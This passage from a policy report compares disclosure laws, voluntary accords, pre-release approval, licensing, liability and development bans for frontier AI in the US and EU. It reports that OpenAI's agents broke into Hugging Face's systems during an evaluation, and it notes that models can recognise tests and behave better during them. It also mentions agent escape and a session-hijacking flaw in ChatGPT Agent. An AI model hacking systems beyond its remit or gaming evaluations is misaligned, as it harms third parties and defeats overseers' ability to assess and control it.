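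| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Regular review by an independent evaluator | Developer, but government could block or deter a release |

OpenAI's blueprint would require federal testing of the most capable models but would not let the testers block a release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the testing would be effective only if the testing agency had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

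Three months later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wanted governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but didn't explain who could enforce them against a company that disagreed.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have more confidence in private verifiers. King expects them to compete on quality, speed and price, and expects the threat of losing their licences to keep them rigorous. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, warns that companies may shop for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government could rate evaluators and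 randomly assign the best ones to developers, which would limit the competition for clients that King and Freedman favour.

The bill's sponsors also differ over whether to stop at disclosure and audits. Obernolte presented the bill as a way to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. His co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called it "only the first step", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

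### Whether the rules protect large companies from rivals

Critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it would burden their rivals more. Fortune (2026) reported on this suspicion in August, after OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53.

Some of the companies' positions are hard to explain that way. Lehane writes that OpenAI has supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which spare smaller developers the heavier duties. Anthropic also asked to exempt small companies and invited start-ups to suggest where to draw the line. In California, OpenAI wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. A month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's proposal to let government block dangerous releases could also stop its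 own products.

Other evidence fits the charge better. Anthropic said in 2025 that its proposed framework resembled policies it and other leading developers already had, so making it law would have required little new work from them. Silicon Valley had opposed SB 1047, which would have required much more. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills it backed in September, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Two of the four, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors but don't require OpenAI to hire one. The companies may also have commercial motives unrelated to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and prospective investors may prefer a company that looks responsible.

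The competitor most likely to suffer is a well-funded newcomer about to cross the size threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology compares OpenAI's proposed audits and tests to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Established companies already have safety staff and written procedures, but a newcomer would have to build them. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover such a company sooner than the state laws do, because its computing threshold is a tenth of theirs and high research spending could bring a company under the rules before it had any revenue. That would suit an incumbent that wanted to slow a competitor, but it would also close the gap that King identified, since a laboratory with no customers can still train a dangerous model. We therefore can't infer the companies' motive from their support for such a rule. The harm to competition depends on how much compliance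 costs a newcomer relative to its budget.

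## The case for voluntary measures and existing law

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He and President Trump promise to enforce existing laws strictly. Supporters of this approach think general laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime should deal with harm from AI, and that special duties for frontier developers would produce more paperwork than safety.

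Some supporters of voluntary measures and existing law want no oversight designed for AI. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that government should deal with problems if they appear. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate model development.

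Others, now including the Trump administration, accept outside tests and audits if they are voluntary. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the administration's framework as favouring innovation "without new regulatory bodies", but the administration has also invited developers to submit models for testing and negotiated a safety accord with six companies.

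Neither opposing a particular bill nor signing the accord shows whether a group prefers voluntary measures or mandatory rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that civil society and labour groups, as well as industry, opposed the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord and also support mandatory rules.

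### What existing law can reach

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a federal crime, whether or not the intruder uses Larkfield's model. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to prioritize such cases. Those cases include the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A patient injured by the break-in could sue Larkfield for negligence. If Larkfield had advertised safeguards that it never installed, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

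Investigators can also see more than the public can see under a disclosure law. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. SB 53 lets Larkfield redact parts of the safety framework it publishes, but an investigator with a subpoena can demand the unredacted version. Officials could use this power where they suspect wrongdoing, without requiring regular filings from other developers.

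But officials need a reason to suspect something before they investigate. An investigation would have been useful when the intruder had copied Larkfield's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, but officials would have had no particular reason to open one unless the company or an employee told them about the intrusion.

Criminal law has a further gap. The main federal computer crime statute generally punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. If a company's AI agents break into another company's systems without being instructed to, a prosecutor may be unable to show that any person intended it. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. In October 2026 the administration created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes considering "whether and how"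 existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts. Even under a clear rule, victims couldn't recover more than the company was able to pay.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Opponents of disclosure laws argue that legislators are setting reporting requirements for disasters they can't yet describe, which could make early practices legally binding. Suppose researchers find in 2029 that examining a model's internal calculations detects dangerous knowledge much better than asking it questions. If Larkfield still promised the old tests in its framework, its staff would have to run them, and its compliance auditor would have to check that they did.

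This is a small problem under the state laws, because Larkfield can change its tests whenever it likes by publishing a new version of its framework. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, which would have the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements by regulation. A company couldn't replace those requirements itself if they became outdated.

It has also become harder to call all the risks speculative. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the June order to the arrival of models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale. That evidence led an administration that had resisted AI regulation to change its approach. The evidence doesn't show that a model will help someone cause a pandemic, so a sceptic could accept rules on cyberattacks and still object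 to rules on biological weapons.

Another worry is that a modest disclosure law could lead to a heavier one. Recent history gives this some support. California enacted disclosure without audits in 2025, and Illinois added audits less than a year later. But legislatures have also retreated, as when California replaced SB 1047 with the much lighter SB 53 and Virginia turned a licensing bill into a study. Many supporters of disclosure openly want it to inform later laws, so the disagreement is about whether legislators would respond sensibly to what they learned. Someone who expects them to overreact to every alarming report has a reason to oppose even a reporting rule that costs developers little.

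The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts generally let legislatures require companies to state plain facts about what they sell, but are more sceptical of laws that make companies express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

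An opponent could argue that SB 53 similarly forces Larkfield to give opinions, such as how serious a risk is and whether its safeguards are adequate. The comparison is imperfect, because people disagree politically about what counts as hate speech in a way that they don't about a model's score on a virology test. A challenge to the duty to discuss risk would therefore be more likely to succeed than a challenge to the duty to state a release date in a transparency report, or to file incident reports that only officials read. The preliminary ruling against xAI doesn't settle these questions, because it concerned only summaries of training data.

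**China.** Trump abandoned an earlier version of the June order on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The fear is that writing reports will take American engineers' time away from improving their models, while Chinese competitors, who are largely beyond the reach of a state attorney general, keep improving theirs.

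This is a strong argument against making companies wait for approval, since a few months can matter when models improve so quickly, but a much weaker one against disclosure. The state laws impose no waiting period, and Larkfield can publish its transparency report on the day of release. The report takes some staff time, but that won't cause a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI to lose its lead. Some reporting requirements, such as the FRONTIER Act's requirement to report stolen weights, could even help protect the lead, since the thief might be a foreign government.

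### Testing by agreement

The federal government already tests models with their developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the center's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

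A regulator would struggle to work that fast. Engineers may also speak more frankly to a tester who can't fine them. But the arrangement works only while the company wants to be tested, and the company can ignore a finding that would be expensive to fix.

Trump's June order added a second route, through the National Security Agency (NSA). It works in roughly this way:

1. The NSA runs classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.
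2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They can include operators of critical infrastructure, who get time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

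Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) places the 30 days before release to the partners, while Crowell & Moring places them before public release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* shares Morrison Foerster's reading, under which the public could wait longer than 30 days because the partners' early access comes after that period. A developer that took part could therefore lose more time than it ever would under SB 53.

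The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or permit. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" but acknowledges that some may object to the review's length. Developers may not feel free to refuse, however. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form", and a company that hopes to sell to federal agencies has an obvious reason to cooperate.

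The administration also kept the details private. It met the leading companies at the White House in early August, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. They have good reason to be, because a company can't plan for rules it can't read. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the full text as it works on its own rules for frontier AI. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help people train a model to pass them, but that doesn't explain why the procedure for taking part should also be secret.

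### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

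The accord fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
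- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The accord calls for an independent board committee, which none of the state laws requires. It could also produce audits before Illinois begins requiring them in 2028. Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

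The outside auditor's work resembles a compliance audit. Larkfield isn't a signatory, but if it were, its auditor could confirm that staff ran the biology test and applied the 80 percent threshold as the company intended. The accord wouldn't require the auditor to assess whether 80 percent was too high.

The accord also omits most of what makes an audit required by law useful to outsiders. The company doesn't have to publish the auditor's report or send it to an official. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on an audit too narrow to cover the serious risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter standards, but the omissions are plain from the accord's text.

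Private standards could fill some of these gaps without a law. Desai describes a new service from an American accountants' association and a company called AIUC. It combines a conventional examination of a business's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Customers who want reliable products may come to demand such checks, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

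The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law might give it some force, because the FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about its practices. The FTC would have a straightforward case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. It would be harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", since the accord doesn't define the word. No law stops a company from openly withdrawing.

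The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards together, which carries legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Competitors who agree to slow down may be protecting their profits as well as the public. If Congress set the standards, companies that followed them would have much less to fear from such suits.

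According to the accord, it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. Members of the task force met the companies on December 3, 2026, and agreed on the first dates. SpaceX represented Musk's AI business at the meeting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the dates.

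| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord | January 31, 2027 |

These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls them "official deadlines", but the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet on time. None of the dates is for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December and have no findings a year later without missing a deadline.

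### What earlier pledges achieved

President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, including promises to test models before release and protect unreleased weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

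A company with a low score may have kept its promise to guard its weights but published nothing about how it does so. The public then can't tell it apart from a company that ignored the promise. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish how they protect their weights.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it removed that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A promise by one company is fragile because a company that stops alone may lose customers to a rival that continues, and the public may be no safer. Disclosure laws wouldn't have prevented the change, though, since they let a developer remove a commitment from its framework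 as long as it does so openly.

Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that OpenAI twice held back its own work in 2026 with no law ordering it to. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Safety concerns later led it to shelve a model planned for October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions delayed the company's work and probably cost it money. They are good evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of a release date.

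The pauses are weaker evidence that a developer will stop early enough. The training pause came after OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, and OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had argued in June that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The pauses show that his claim is too sweeping. But a company under more financial pressure, or with a rival closer behind, might have chosen differently, and the accord contains no promise to pause.

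## The case for stronger rules

OpenAI chose to pause some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Had it continued, no state disclosure law would have let an official order it to stop. People who want stronger rules base their case on that gap. They accept that publication and audits are useful, but doubt that a developer that writes its own standard and picks its own release date will stay cautious when doing so costs it money.

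### Why promises and reports may not be enough

A compliance audit can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose a rival of Larkfield promises to restrict any model that lets beginners score 40 percent on the biology test, and to repeat the test monthly, but misses one month. Larkfield keeps its threshold of 80 percent, promises a single test, and this time runs it on schedule. The Illinois auditor might report a deviation at the rival and none at Larkfield, although the rival controls its model more tightly. A company's lawyers will notice this and advise it to promise less.

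Publication may also come too late. Larkfield could publish its transparency report and open the model to customers at the same time, and the audit report might follow most of a year later. If Larkfield had released the weights publicly, nobody could recall the downloaded copies by then.

A court also cannot undo the worst harms. It can order Larkfield to pay for a hospital's damaged computers, but no payment can bring back people killed in an epidemic.

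Competition makes it harder to rely on companies' goodwill. Suppose Larkfield and its rival each find a dangerous flaw in a new model, and each needs three months to fix it. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other. Whatever its rival does, Larkfield earns $1 billion more by releasing at once, and the same is true for the rival. Both may then release flawed models, even though they would have preferred for both to wait. Unlike a disclosure law, a binding standard would remove the reward for releasing first.

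The heads of the leading companies have acted somewhat in line with this reasoning. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Each could have slowed his own company, which suggests that none wanted to do it alone.

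The federal government already has some power over AI developers. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A law governing such orders could specify in advance which dangers would justify one and how companies could contest it.

Legislators could respond to these arguments by requiring approval before release, licensing developers, making them liable for harm, or limiting AI development. Each measure would work without the others but would leave different dangers unaddressed.

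### Approval before release

An approval rule requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, while an emergency power requires officials to show that the model is dangerous before they can stop it. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the developer can then release the model under an emergency power but not under an approval rule.

One 2026 proposal for mandatory audits before release would work in these steps:

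1. The government sets a safety standard, including how much risk is tolerable.
2. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model, and the tools supplied with it, meet the standard.
3. An independent auditor examines the safety case.
4. The regulator blocks the release if the case falls short, and the developer can improve the model or the evidence and try again.
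5. After release, the developer reports incidents, which may reveal dangers that the audit missed.

For example, the regulator might set Larkfield's biology threshold at 40 percent. Larkfield's model raised beginners' scores to 60 percent, so the company could not release it until it had added filters and shown the auditor that they brought the score below 40 percent.

The proposal would start with the ten to twelve largest developers, roughly those spending at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. It would also cover any smaller developer that built an equally dangerous model or released a capable one with open weights. California would go first, because most leading American developers have their headquarters there and other states have often followed its standards. The proposal does not specify what probability of what harm should stop a release, which is the hardest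 number to set.

**The Hawley-Blumenthal bill.** The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to requiring government approval before a model is released. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and weights if the department needed them. A company that refused could not release its model. The testers would attack the model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated criminal and give the company a formal report on the risks.

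The bill requires companies to take part in testing but sets no pass mark. If the testers found that Larkfield's model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, Larkfield could still release it. But the bill doesn't define taking part or give the testers a deadline, so the department might delay a release by arguing that a company hasn't taken part until the tests are finished.

The bill's definitions would make a poor pass-fail standard anyway. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any behaviour contrary to a model's instructions, so a chatbot answering in English after its operator asked for French would arguably count as one. Adverse incidents include a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which no test of a single model can measure.

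These broad terms are less of a problem because the programme is meant mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. It would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks and might escape their control. Those options could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

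MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The analysis, which gives its author's personal views, welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing AI and for keeping officials informed as the technology changes. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

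That same month, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reported that the bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

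Anthropic has since drafted a narrower version. Under its draft bill, according to CNA, which cites Politico, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would not help much with a model whose risks are uncertain, because officials would have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent.

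Among civil-society critics of the federal bills, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, comes closest to wanting an approval requirement. In its November 2026 roadmap, the group asks for liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Others mainly objected that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would displace state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave Americans too little protection to justify overriding the states. Such critics might accept disclosure and audits if states could still add to them.

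Requiring approval before release also doesn't cover what happens earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a regulator who controlled only releases would have had no release to block.

### Licences for developers

A licence applies to the company, and a legislature could require one before training begins. The regulator could refuse a licence to a company with weak security or too few safety staff, and withdraw it if the company later broke the rules. Unlike approval before release, licensing could therefore reduce the danger of stolen weights or of an agent escaping from a test. Registration in New York and Illinois does not give officials this power to refuse or withdraw permission.

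Altman suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal called for licensing by an independent body in a framework they published that September. But their 2025 bill would only have the Department of Energy recommend licensing requirements.

A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a licence that many people depend on. If hospitals and banks used Larkfield's model every day, shutting it down could itself cause serious harm. The regulator would need milder options, such as forbidding Larkfield to train new models while its existing products stayed in service. A licence also gives little assurance about any particular model, because a well-run company can still build a dangerous one. A legislature that wanted to control both badly run companies and dangerous models would need to license the companies and approve the models.

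### Liability for harm

Liability lets developers make their own decisions but holds them responsible for the results. On September 30, 2026, Hawley called for developers to be held responsible when AI agents they designed recklessly cause serious damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His planned bill would also make users liable for deploying agents recklessly. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. That would narrow the gap in computer-crime law, which generally requires proof that someone intended the break-in.

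Hawley distrusts rules that AI companies help write, and relying on liability leaves fewer rules for them to influence. In October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Liability works well for safeguards that are cheap compared with what the company could lose. The filter that cuts Larkfield's 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster by 90 percent prevents $450 million in expected damage to society. But if Larkfield has only $20 billion to lose, the filter saves Larkfield itself

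$20 billion × 1/1,000 × 90% = $18 million.

Larkfield would buy the filter for $1 million but would have no financial reason to buy it for $100 million, even though society would gain more than four times that amount. If victims had to prove recklessness and sometimes failed, Larkfield would be willing to spend even less.

A legislature could raise the limit by making developers carry insurance. An insurer with $100 billion to pay out would have a reason to demand the more expensive filter. The filter would cut the insurer's expected payments by $90 million and Larkfield's expected losses by $18 million, more than its $100 million price in total. But the insurer would have to estimate the same unknown probability as everyone else, and might refuse to cover the worst disasters.

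### Limits on development

Some people think that no test or licence could make certain systems safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said on September 3, 2026 that they would introduce a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN, their summary of the bill covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or dominate humans, including by overthrowing the government.

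The ban's threshold depends on how a court would read that definition. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed most expert virologists on one test. If outperforming people in a single field is enough, the ban would cover models already on sale. If a system must outperform people in nearly every field, a company might not know that it had built a banned system until training was over. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses a narrower definition, under which a system must have broad ability, work autonomously for long periods and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

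The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would allow development to continue but require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. A shutdown mechanism would help with a model running on the company's own machines, but not with a stolen copy.

A US ban would leave foreign companies free to continue, so many supporters of a halt want a treaty. Researchers at MIRI drafted one in November 2025. It would ban keeping computing hardware equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that could make dangerous training easier.

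Enforcement would be difficult even if the United States and China both signed. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect did the reinforcement learning for a model with 32 billion weights on computers spread across the public internet, some with consumer graphics cards. The model was far from the frontier, but the project showed that part of the work doesn't need a large data centre. Officials would have to monitor ordinary computers or suppress the methods. They would also struggle to tell which research to restrict, since the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models was about machine translation.

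Supporters of requiring approval argue that strict standards could achieve much of what a halt would. If no developer could show that its next model was safe enough, none could release it. The standards would also have to cover training, because otherwise a company could keep building more powerful models for its own use.

### The EU AI Act as a working example

European law already goes beyond disclosure and compliance audits, although it doesn't require government approval for each new general-purpose model. The AI Act has separate rules for the models and for how people use them.

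Developers of all general-purpose models have had to follow the EU AI Act's basic rules since August 2, 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They must also give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do.

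**Models with systemic risk.** The developer of a model with systemic risk, normally one trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attempts to defeat its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

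The biggest difference between this law and SB 315 is this law's duty to reduce risk. Illinois requires Larkfield to describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it described. A European regulator could decide that Larkfield's 80 percent threshold was too high even if Larkfield had followed its own framework.

The EU AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, so the European Commission invited independent experts to write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Developers can sign the code, which came out in July 2025, or show that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk.

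Signatories write a safety framework, as they would in California, but they must also define the level of risk they will accept and proceed only if the model stays within it. They must report each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release, to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The developer still proposes the limit and so still has an incentive to choose a weak one, but the AI Office can question the choice.

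The code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe with respect to the risk being assessed. It can also proceed without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

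Other rules apply to high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, pricing health insurance or running part of a medical device. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Before putting the system on the market, the maker must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. For most uses outside regulated products, the maker does this check itself.

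A July 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to The Legal 500, the rules generally won't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The postponement doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

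Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can make them withdraw it afterwards.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models when enforcement began. If several developers released major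 models in the same month, the unit would have to choose which to examine closely.

| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10^25 operations; makers and users of high-risk systems | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| What the reviewer judges | Whether the developer adequately assesses and reduces risk | Whether the developer follows its framework and the law's publication rules |
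| Who reviews | The AI Office; also independent evaluators, for signatories of the code | An auditor whom the developer hires |
| Whether the reviewer tests the model | The AI Office may; the code's evaluators must, with exceptions | Not required |
| Approval before release | None for general-purpose models; conformity assessment for high-risk systems | None, but a large developer must have filed its disclosure statement |
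| Who may block a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Nobody, on the ground that the model is dangerous |

### Objections to approval and licensing

Europe's experience with high-risk AI systems supports the objection that regulators have no agreed standard for approving models. Lawmakers postponed the rules for those systems partly because the technical standards were late, according to The Legal 500. Judging whether software sorts job applications fairly is hard, even with many past decisions to study. Estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is harder, because there are no past AI catastrophes to study. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Official approval based on weak evidence might make the public less careful than no approval at all.

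Supporters reply that aviation, medicine and nuclear power faced similar uncertainty, and that companies developed better safety methods because regulators demanded evidence. Their experience gives good reason to expect progress, but less reason to trust the first standards. Aviation regulators learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people, but an AI regulator shouldn't have to learn from a disaster that kills millions. A legislature could begin with dangers that testers already measure fairly well, such as a model's ability to break into computers, and add others as the methods improve.

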